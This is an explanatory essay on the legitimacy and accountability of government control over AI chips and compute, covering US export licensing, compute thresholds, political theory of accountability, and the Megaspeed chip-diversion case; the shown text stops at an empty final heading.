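# Democratic legitimacy and accountability in governing AI compute and chip supply

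## How AI chips are made, sold and licensed

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of this power comes from AI chips, which are processors for data centers, and governments now play a large part in deciding who gets them. The United States requires exporters to get permission before sending advanced chips to many foreign buyers. Local authorities decide whether a data center can be built on a given site. Some researchers want the state to approve very large computations before they run. All of this is called compute governance, which is the use of control over compute, or of information about it, to pursue policy aims for AI.

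Like any public power, the power to govern AI compute and chip supply must be legitimate, meaning the people subject to it have good reason to accept it as rightful. Someone must also answer for it, and who that is depends on who makes each decision. The decisions occur at different stages, from a chip's design to its use.

### From design to data center

The H200, for example, is an AI chip that the Californian company Nvidia designs but does not make. Nvidia's engineers use specialized software sold by a handful of firms, then send the finished design to a fab, or chip factory, owned by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon with light. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance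 of Artificial Intelligence*), so a buyer that ASML turns away will not find another supplier soon.

Three firms, two of them South Korean, supply the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC or an outside packaging company joins the parts into one unit and tests it. A server maker puts eight of these units into a machine, which it or a distributor sells to a data center. There, networking equipment connects thousands of chips into a single cluster. Amazon's cloud business announced one cluster of 20,000 H100s, the H200's predecessor. Sastry and colleagues estimate that it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

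Most AI developers rent their chips over the internet from a compute provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China. Renting lets a customer in one country use chips in another without any hardware crossing a border, which has been very hard to regulate under export law.

A few companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips, while many assemble servers and resell them. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share of data center processor design was above 90 percent when Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024. Those figures are old, and China has been building its own supply chain, but design and manufacturing remain concentrated. Server assembly and resale provide the opportunities for diversion, in which a chip is passed to a user whom its license or the law does not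 allow.

No single government has authority over the whole AI chip supply chain. The US government regulates much of it through the foreign direct product rule, which can apply American export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. A chip that a Taiwanese company makes on a Dutch machine may therefore need a license from the US Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the US government widened the rule in 2020 and again in 2024, and negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

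### Why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms

Sastry and eighteen coauthors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. They compare compute with data, algorithms and human talent on four properties and rate compute high on all four.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they fill a building, draw as much electricity as a town and need permits, whereas a dataset fits on a disk. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at no cost, and the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method shows how hard it is to withdraw one. Chips are also quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and measure their speed, memory and connections, but nobody has a comparable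 measure of a research team's talent. Finally, the chip supply chain is concentrated. A government that can influence TSMC or ASML has leverage over the supply of nearly every advanced AI chip, and no firm holds a similar position over the world's data.

The ratings are the authors' judgments, and they apply to hardware rather than to how people use it. A satellite image may show a data center, though a determined owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. The image will not show whether the machines are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. A regulator needs the operator's records to learn that, which raises privacy questions. The properties may also weaken over time. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites.

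What would a government do with this hold? The same paper names three uses.

Visibility means knowing who develops and runs large AI systems. Know-your-customer rules, which require compute providers to identify their customers, would help with this, as would an international registry of AI chips. Allocation means changing who has compute, for example through subsidized computing time for universities or an export ban. Enforcement means using compute to secure compliance with other rules, for example by cutting off a developer that ignores a safety law. The paper also discusses chips that can connect only to a limited number of others, and multiparty control, in which several separate parties must approve a large computation before it can run.

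Export controls and subsidies are ordinary policy, but chips with limited networking did not exist when Heim, Anderljung and Belfield described them in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). All three also worked on the longer paper, and they acknowledge that the concentration that makes chips governable would also help a government that wanted to abuse its power or a company that wanted to capture its regulator.

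### Four permissions

In debates about compute, "licensing" can mean any of four permissions, and different people answer for each.

| Permission | What it allows | Who grants it in the United States | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export license | Sending controlled AI chips to a named foreign buyer | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), with other departments | Exists |
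| Data center permit | Building a data center on a particular site | Mostly local and state authorities | Exists |
| Fab permit or subsidy | Building a chip factory, or receiving public money for it | Local, state and federal authorities for permits; mainly the Commerce Department for federal subsidies | Exists |
| Training license | Running a very large training computation | Nobody | Proposal only |

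County boards that approve data centers have no say over who rents the chips inside them, and export officials in Washington cannot approve buildings. A permit requirement binds anyone who wants to build, whereas a subsidy gives the government influence only over firms that want the money. The United States and the European Union have each committed about $50 billion to chip manufacturing, according to Sastry and colleagues.

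People confuse the proposal to license AI training with existing law more often than any other proposal. Supporters want developers to get approval before training because a finished model is easy to copy and takes little hardware to run, so later controls may fail. Opponents expect a license to shut out smaller competitors and centralize power. The United States has no such license. *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an October survey by the law firm Slaughter and May, finds no single, comprehensive federal law on AI development. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 also disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements for developing or distributing AI models.

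The administration has a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models, which it reportedly completed in August 2026 and did not publish. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats the framework as licensing in practice, while Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. This dispute is about the release of finished models, and the federal government does not issue permits to begin training runs.

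### How BIS handles an export license

BIS takes its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers the export of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. An older statute had lapsed, and presidents had kept the controls in place under emergency powers until ECRA "restored legislative authority to the President" (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Congress granted the general power, and the executive branch decides which chips, countries and buyers the controls cover.

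Those choices have changed often. By January 2025, license requirements covered chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more and some slower chips with high performance density, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 16,000. Exporters already needed licenses for shipments to some 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China and certain other states, wherever those companies operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients that have American headquarters or parent companies.

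*Part 750*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation on license processing, then sets the timetable for an application. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS must approve it, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it recommends denial, it must give reasons and cite the law behind them. If it makes no recommendation in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

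When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides after considering their recommendations. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, which decides by majority vote, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president. The process should end or reach the president within 90 days, not counting pauses for several reasons, such as a check on the foreign buyer. An applicant facing denial receives written reasons, as far as national security permits, and may respond and later appeal. The exporter and the departments therefore get a hearing, but the public, the exporter's competitors and the people whom the chips may affect have no part in the process.

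Every application follows the same timetable, but the reviewers' starting point depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumed answer and weigh the particular chips, buyer and use. Either policy can lead to approval or refusal.

Until January 2026, applications to sell the H200 chip to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to case-by-case review. Under its conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, exports may not delay American orders, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen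 its remote users. Faster chips stayed under the presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Much of the decision is therefore made when BIS sets the default, and it issued this rule without prior public comment, as ECRA allows.

The November 2026 rule extends the idea of an export further by requiring a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that gives companies from China and other listed countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a license. This is the closest American law comes to licensing the use of compute, although the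 requirement depends on who the customer is, regardless of how large or risky a particular computation is.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, doubts that ECRA authorizes all of the rule. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Although BIS signed the rule, its own announcement says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so responsibility for it extends beyond BIS. Neither body has a standing right of review under the ordinary licensing procedure.

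### Compute thresholds

Export law regulates hardware by how fast it can work, while rules for AI developers more often use the total number of operations that go into training a model. The total is speed multiplied by time, so a cluster running at its full speed of 10²⁰ operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to train it. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted three or four models above the threshold. The threshold is still law, and the duties have applied since August 2025.

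President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later.

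Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. The compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months, a pace that would cover the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about 20 months. Training compute is also only a rough guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

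Within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that set the American threshold (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). The same figure, 10²⁶, had just appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration export rule that would have required a license to send the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of large unpublished models abroad. The Trump administration never enforced that rule, and BIS deleted the control on weights in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

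## What legitimacy and accountability require of those who control compute

President Biden set a reporting threshold for large training runs by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order. Voters had elected both men, but Congress voted on neither decision. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether either decision was legitimate, because they have different ideas of where legitimacy comes from.

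### Input, throughput and output

Much of the theory comes from scholars of the European Union, which makes binding rules without a directly elected government. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, divided democratic legitimacy into input legitimacy, which comes from public participation, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy, which comes from rules that solve the public's problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2013) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how competently, openly and accountably officials make decisions, and whether they consult the people with an interest in them.

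Chip licensing draws on all three kinds of legitimacy. Congress supplied input when it passed ECRA. Throughput covers the timetable for applications, the reasons officials give, and the consultations they hold or skip. Output legitimacy depends on whether the controls keep chips from dangerous users at a tolerable cost. Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely mostly on output because it lacked both an elected government and a people with a strong common identity. Officials who defend chip controls on national security grounds are also appealing to output.

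Good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but Schmidt finds that throughput works differently. Few people will forgive a bad policy because officials followed a careful procedure, but corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure damages trust even in a policy that voters chose and that works. If an official sold one export license for a bribe, people would doubt the other licenses too, including the sound ones. This is a claim about how the public sees institutions, and the public can be wrong, so it doesn't settle whether people have good reason to accept a decision.

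### An actor and a forum

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines an actor, such as an official or an agency, as accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and when it may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an auditor who finds waste usually has to leave the punishment to parliament. This definition is narrower than politicians' use of "accountability" for almost anything good in government, and an observer can check whether an actor meets it.

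For BIS, the forum might be a congressional committee, a court or the department's internal watchdog, its inspector general. Bovens also lists professional bodies and, more doubtfully, interest groups and the public, which often lack any power to judge or punish. Each forum applies its own standard. A court asks whether BIS stayed within the law, while a committee may ask whether the policy was wise, so an agency can satisfy one and fail the other. Forums also struggle to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a decision and none clearly made it, a difficulty called the problem of many hands.

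A decision can be lawful and still lack legitimacy or accountability. BIS acted lawfully when it relaxed its review of H200 sales without asking for comments first, but the public had no chance to object before the change took effect.

Popularity is also different from legitimacy. Suppose most Americans wanted BIS to refuse every license application from a company they disliked. The company would still have no reason to accept the refusals as rightful if BIS approved identical sales by its competitors.

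Transparency can help a forum hold officials to account, but it cannot replace the forum. Even if BIS published the buyer and the number of chips for every license on the day it granted it, no official would have to answer questions about any of them. A closed hearing before legislators who can cut the agency's budget would come closer to accountability, although the public would see less.

Effectiveness is also separate from legitimacy and accountability. A control might keep every H200 away from the Chinese military but leave a university with nowhere to complain if BIS refused it a license by mistake. Smugglers might also get chips past a rule that Congress authorized, BIS explained and a court upheld.

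### The case for democratic procedures

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets out what anyone who governs other people owes them. He is a philosopher writing about opaque software, such as the programs that inform decisions on bail, but his standards apply to power in general. Applied to compute, they support this argument:

1. Control over compute is power over what other people can do.
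2. People who hold such power must be able to justify it to those subject to it.
3. Officials who grant and refuse licenses at their own discretion, without explanation, do not provide that justification.
4. Control over compute therefore needs democratic procedures.

Each step is open to challenge, and the last claims more than it may seem to.

### Control over compute as power over people

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Export licensing fits this definition well. An official in Washington can decide whether a data center in Indonesia gets the chips it ordered, and the data center has no similar power over the official. Whoever writes the licensing rules has even more power, because a single threshold applies to thousands of later decisions.

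Control over compute gives more power when buyers have fewer alternatives. A company that cannot buy an H200 may be able to rent one, buy a slower chip or turn to a Chinese supplier, but a chipmaker that ASML turns away has no such alternatives. Lazar allows for such differences and sets less demanding requirements for power when the stakes are low.

Approving a license is also an exercise of power. If a foreign police force buys chips to run a surveillance system, the license affects the people under surveillance, who took no part in the application. Companies hold this kind of power too. Nvidia can choose which customers to serve first when chips are scarce, and a compute provider can close an account. Lazar criticizes political philosophers for focusing too narrowly on the state, and his standards would apply to a company that governed others with similar stakes.

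### Why a wise regulator would still owe reasons

Lazar argues that power over others needs justification because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some people above others, and takes decisions about shared life out of collective control. A good purpose can outweigh these objections, but only if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it about as well, and even then some cause for regret remains. So besides pursuing good ends, the powerful must have the right to hold their power and must exercise it properly, under public rules that treat like cases alike and that people can enforce against them.

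Suppose a regulator licenses every sale that a fair and well-informed public would approve and refuses all the others. It takes no bribes and never gives reasons for its decisions. Some philosophers think a right to rule requires only competence, and on their view nobody has grounds for complaint.

Even if a regulator licensed chip sales wisely, people outside it could not know that. Regulators normally earn trust through a good record, but licensing produces little evidence of whether decisions were good. When the regulator refuses a sale, no one learns what the buyer would have done with the chips. When it approves one, any harm may come years later and far away. Outsiders could not tell a wise regulator from a lucky one, or from one whose favoritism nobody had discovered.

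Lazar goes further and considers it almost true by definition that a state is not legitimate if its citizens cannot tell whether it acts legitimately, even if it uses its power for good ends. In his view, people who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals do not stand as equals to those officials. He makes a similar point about authority with the example of a town that picks 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. When a constable orders a resident to pick up some litter, the resident cannot tell the constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

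A defender of competence can answer that the example is troubling mostly because we don't know whether the regulator is wise. If a perfectly reliable test showed that it was, much of the unease would disappear. That seems right, though an objection about equality would remain. But the answer offers little defense of real regulators, because no such test exists and asking for their reasons is one of the few ways to find out how well they decide.

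The duty to explain is also limited. According to Lazar, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person whom a decision affects. They must be able to explain themselves if asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow, and it may be enough to explain how they make a type of decision. BIS could publish its criteria and the general pattern of its decisions, and let an outside body check the files, without having to publish every license.

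### Who is owed a justification

Chip licensing affects many people outside the political community. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The philosopher Robert Goodin takes it furthest, proposing that everyone in the world have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Under his proposal, Indonesian cloud customers and Taiwanese factory workers would help decide American policy on the H200 chip.

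The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he saw that it could extend the vote beyond a country's borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because American politics affected them so much. The principle also seems to give more influence to those with more at stake, which fits badly with one person, one vote.

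Weaker versions of the principle avoid some of these problems. Fung and Gray point out that a vote is only one form of influence. A law could instead require decision-makers to study how their choices affect outsiders. The principle could also serve as a warning sign, so that when a decision seriously harms people who had no say in it, someone investigates whether an injustice has occurred.

A rival principle would include only the people subject to a government's authority. Even this principle reaches abroad for chips, since a foreign data center that needs a BIS license is subject to American law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct the principle sympathetically in *Enfranchising all subjected* and find problems with even its best version.

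*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy do not make clear what is wrong with being affected by a decision. The objection has force here. If BIS grants Nvidia a license, a competing chip designer may lose a sale, but it is hard to see how the license wrongs that competitor. An effect on someone's interests is a reason to ask whether officials should have heard from that person, but a further argument is needed to show that the person should have had a vote.

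### Secrecy, speed and expertise

The third premise, about unexplained discretion, is only partly true of BIS, which gives reasons to applicants facing denial but does not explain individual decisions to the public. Defenders of the present system can argue that this secrecy is unavoidable, because a public explanation might reveal how American intelligence learned that a buyer was a front for a foreign army.

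Some secrecy is surely necessary, but it does not excuse officials from giving reasons. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks 2020), a study of US national security decisions, finds that officials often write reasons that only other officials will read, and that the practice does some good. Writing reasons slows a decision down and exposes it to criticism from other offices. Colleagues remember the reasons and object when a later decision contradicts them. The reasons may also become public one day, so a careful official will consider how they would look in a newspaper.

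Secret reasons are still a weak check. Few people read them, those readers tend to think alike, and some work for the person giving the reasons. Deeks cites Justice Department memoranda approving harsh interrogation methods, which other officials relied on for several years. Courts and Congress are better audiences because they can review classified reasons and hold officials to account in confidence. Deeks thinks secret reasons are better than none, but that public reasons are almost always preferable. For chip licensing, this suggests keeping the intelligence about a particular buyer secret, showing it to a judge or a congressional committee, and publishing the policy that officials applied.

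If BIS announced a new control months in advance, buyers could stock up before it took effect. That is a reason against consultation beforehand, but accountability, as Bovens defines it, mainly happens after the fact, so an agency can act first and explain itself in the following weeks. Chips, however, are hard to recall once they have left the country. A forum that meets later can punish a bad approval but can't undo it, so the case for a prior check is stronger for approvals than for refusals.

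Officials also know things that the public does not. Deeks accepts that experts may decide better in private than in public, since they have access to information about threats and less need to please anyone. But *Executive Control of Official Facts and the Limits of Constitutional Accountability* (2026), a law review article, notes that whether a threat is imminent or a regulation necessary often depends on data, intelligence and models that the executive produced. When BIS argues that a control is necessary, its critics may have only the administration's own evidence. Expertise is a good reason to let officials make these decisions, but not to make them the only judges of whether they decided well.

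### Elected governments and passing coalitions

Another reply is that licensing officials already have democratic authority, and need no more, because Americans elected the Congress that passed ECRA and the president who carries it out.

Bovens describes democracy as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants, and accountability runs back along the same chain. An official near the end of it has a much better claim to decide who may buy chips than a company executive or a self-appointed panel of experts.

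The reply holds only if the chain of authority is intact. If WilmerHale's doubts about the November 2026 rule on remote access are right, part of that rule lacks authority. It is also unclear whom Congress should question about the rule, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had a role in writing it.

Even an unbroken chain of authorization establishes only who may decide. Lazar compares authorization to consent, which counts for little unless people know what they are agreeing to and can later withdraw it. Voters choose one president for every issue, so they cannot use the same vote to approve of the tariffs and reject the policy on H200s. Elections are therefore a weak check on chip licensing, although they remain the source of its authority.

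Others think that elections provide too little protection for the opposite reason, because they give control of the state to whoever wins. McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, written for a taxpayers' advocacy group, argues that "democratic" control of AI means control by a temporary coalition with its own interests, which may represent 50.1 percent of the population. His example is the Defense Department's decision in February 2026 to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government could have ended its contract and found another supplier, but McGarry thinks it wanted to subdue the company, and he considered the designation likely illegal. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal appeals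 court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, though a California court had already found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation.

The dispute concerned AI models, but a government could use chip licenses in the same way, by approving sales for companies that please it and delaying them for others. McGarry's objection is strong against anyone who thinks that winning an election is enough to make control democratic, but weaker against those who also want losers to be able to fight back. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, call this contestability, which a system of government has when people can challenge its decisions and it responds. They write about AI companies but take the idea from theories of the state, particularly those of Dahl and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Besides elections, Pettit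 considers courts and ombudsmen, through which citizens can dispute decisions that do not serve the public interest. Contestation gives a small group a way to raise a threat that falls mainly on its members and that a majority may overlook.

Cohen and Suzor name three conditions for contestability: people must be able to organize, power must be divided, and critics must have information from independent sources. Chip licensing meets these conditions unevenly. Large chip companies have lawyers and lobbyists and can organize easily, but the people who might be harmed by a bad licensing decision are scattered and may not know about it. Power is divided, at least formally, because courts and Congress are separate from BIS. Independent information is scarce because much of the relevant evidence is confidential or classified. A formal right of challenge would therefore help exporters much more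 than the wider public.

### Limits on power and checks on its use

The argument for democratic procedures applies only if governments control compute, and it doesn't show that they should. A government could also satisfy it by controlling less, as critics of centralization prefer. Sastry and colleagues warn that central authority over large amounts of compute carries serious risks, and they cite two of these critics, Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard.

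Some of those risks are technical. A switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely might also let an attacker disable them, and a central record of who owns chips would be a target for theft. Other risks are political. Companies may capture the regulator, and centralized power has often been used against dissenters, entrenched inequality or led to bad economic decisions. Fair procedures protect against only some of these risks. For example, requiring a hearing before officials cut off a customer's chips does not stop a hacker who has stolen the means to do it. For risks like that, the critics are right that not creating the power is safer than creating it with good rules.

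But even with less state control, a few firms would still dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to use their position for political ends, though they might in the future. McGarry values companies as counterweights to the state. They can serve that purpose, but a dominant company's customers may also need a counterweight to the company. These points don't settle how much control a government should have, but they are reasons to keep its powers narrow and hold it accountable for those it keeps.

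The five guardrails that Sastry and colleagues propose for compute governance do more of the first than of the second.

| Guardrail | What it involves | Limits power or makes it answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI compute | Controls apply to data center AI chips and very large computations, not to consumer devices | Limits whom the regulator can reach |
| Protect privacy | Regulators collect only the information they need, for example by identifying only direct buyers of large amounts of compute | Limits what the regulator can learn |
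| Use compute controls only where prevention is justified | Controls address harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterward | Limits the purposes of control |
| Revisit controlled technologies and thresholds | The regulator checks at least once a year whether its lists are current and its controls work | Limits outdated controls; makes the regulator answerable only if an outside body can question the review |
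| Add substantive and procedural safeguards | The law restricts the types of control, the information that regulators may demand and the entities covered, and it sets procedures for using the powers | Does both |

Limiting controls to large-scale computing would exclude most high-end chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022. Renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost at least $100 million when they wrote, so a control at that level would not have affected students, university laboratories or small firms. They warn that AI chips and consumer chips could become harder to separate if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips. A regulator would then have to give up some control or extend it to ordinary consumers.

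The procedural safeguards in the last guardrail provide most of the accountability. Sastry and colleagues list notice and comment (an agency publishes a draft rule and answers public comments before the rule takes effect), whistleblower protections, inspectors general and consumer advocates inside the regulator, judicial review, advisory boards, and public reports.

Few of these mechanisms amount to accountability on their own by Bovens's definition. Notice and comment takes place before the decision, so it is a form of participation, though it does force an agency to state its reasons. Public reports and whistleblowers supply information that somebody else has to act on. Inspectors general can investigate and criticize but usually depend on others for enforcement, and an agency may ignore an advisory board. Judicial review comes closest to meeting the definition, because a court can require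 an agency to explain itself, judge the explanation and overturn the decision. Deeks notes that American courts strike down agency decisions that lack an acceptable reason.

The list gives the legislature no ongoing role in supervising the regulator. But Sastry and colleagues want the safeguards in statute where possible, which would stop a regulator from dropping them when they became inconvenient.

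## Who answers when chips reach the wrong user

Published reasons and judicial review can make BIS answer for the licenses it grants, but they help less when a chip passes through several companies and countries and reaches a forbidden user without a license. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

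### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Each person involved knows only part of what happened, and none is clearly responsible. Thompson held people responsible if they contributed to the outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, though ignorance does not excuse someone who should have found out. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, which can punish people for things they did not control, and blaming the whole organization, which excuses every individual.

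Thompson wrote about officials within a government, where a superior can at least order a subordinate to hand over a file. The companies in a chip supply chain have no common superior, and each can claim not to know what the next one did.

American export law partly accounts for that plea. A company that exports a chip without a required license can owe a civil fine even if it made an honest mistake. Many diversion rules apply only to a company with "knowledge," but BIS defines the word to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it can infer knowledge from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. Under ECRA, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil fine is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the transaction's value. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, after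 which suppliers need a license to send it American technology and will probably not get one.

| Company | What it can know | What US export law requires | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Its direct buyers and their orders, but little about resale | A license for controlled sales, and no sale with knowledge of a coming violation | Fines, prosecution, loss of export rights |
| Fab or packager | The chip's design and who ordered it | A license for advanced chips unless BIS rules recognize the designer as approved or authorized | The same |
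| Server maker | The buyer and each machine's serial number | A license for controlled sales, and attention to warning signs about the buyer | The same |
| Distributor | Who takes delivery | A license for controlled resale, and truthful statements about the end user | The same, plus the Entity List and fraud charges at home |
| Data center owner | Which chips it holds and who rents them | Permission before it gives companies from China and other listed countries large-scale access | Fines, the Entity List, loss of future supply |
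| Remote user | What it computes and for whom | Usually no license of its own | Loss of access, and the Entity List in some cases |

The companies that know most about how a chip is used are the hardest for American officials to reach. Nvidia has headquarters, staff and money in California, but a distributor in Southeast Asia may have little more than a registered address. Erich Grunewald, a compute researcher, told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that shell companies used in smuggling disappear. The remote user knows what it is computing and has the fewest duties. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes one exception. Since May 2025, BIS has warned that it may list foreign companies that train models for Chinese firms if the work could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

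### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, separated from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology. An Arabic summary of a New York Times investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, reports that a BIS official visited one of its Malaysian data centers in September 2024. Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, which made officials suspect that Megaspeed would send it elsewhere. They had no firm proof but passed their concerns to Nvidia and the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

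In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the next month, after learning that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at some of the chips in its data centers, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about two years after its inquiry began. By then the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

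Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the public evidence does not show how many of its chips reached China, if any did. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contracts from 2024 and 2025, including $13.3 billion of deals for Nvidia hardware. According to Sostav's Russian summary, *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд*, the documents identify neither the end users of the computing power nor any equipment that arrived in China.

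Journalists have had more success working backward from chips found in China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center with links to Megaspeed. Sending these chips to China requires an American license. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filing gave its serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte cited company policy and would not name the buyer, so Bloomberg could not trace the rack further.

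Governments have had similar trouble tracing chips. Singapore's police found that companies under investigation, including Megaspeed, had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police needed records from other countries and from Supermicro, an American server maker, to learn whether the servers went further. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Singapore asked American officials for help in July 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong later said that Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming," according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He also said that Singapore does not enforce American export controls.

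The two governments' versions also conflict on when they first discussed Megaspeed. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry says it learned of American interest in the company in June 2025, but the New York Times reports that American officials raised it after the visit in September 2024.

### What Nvidia knew

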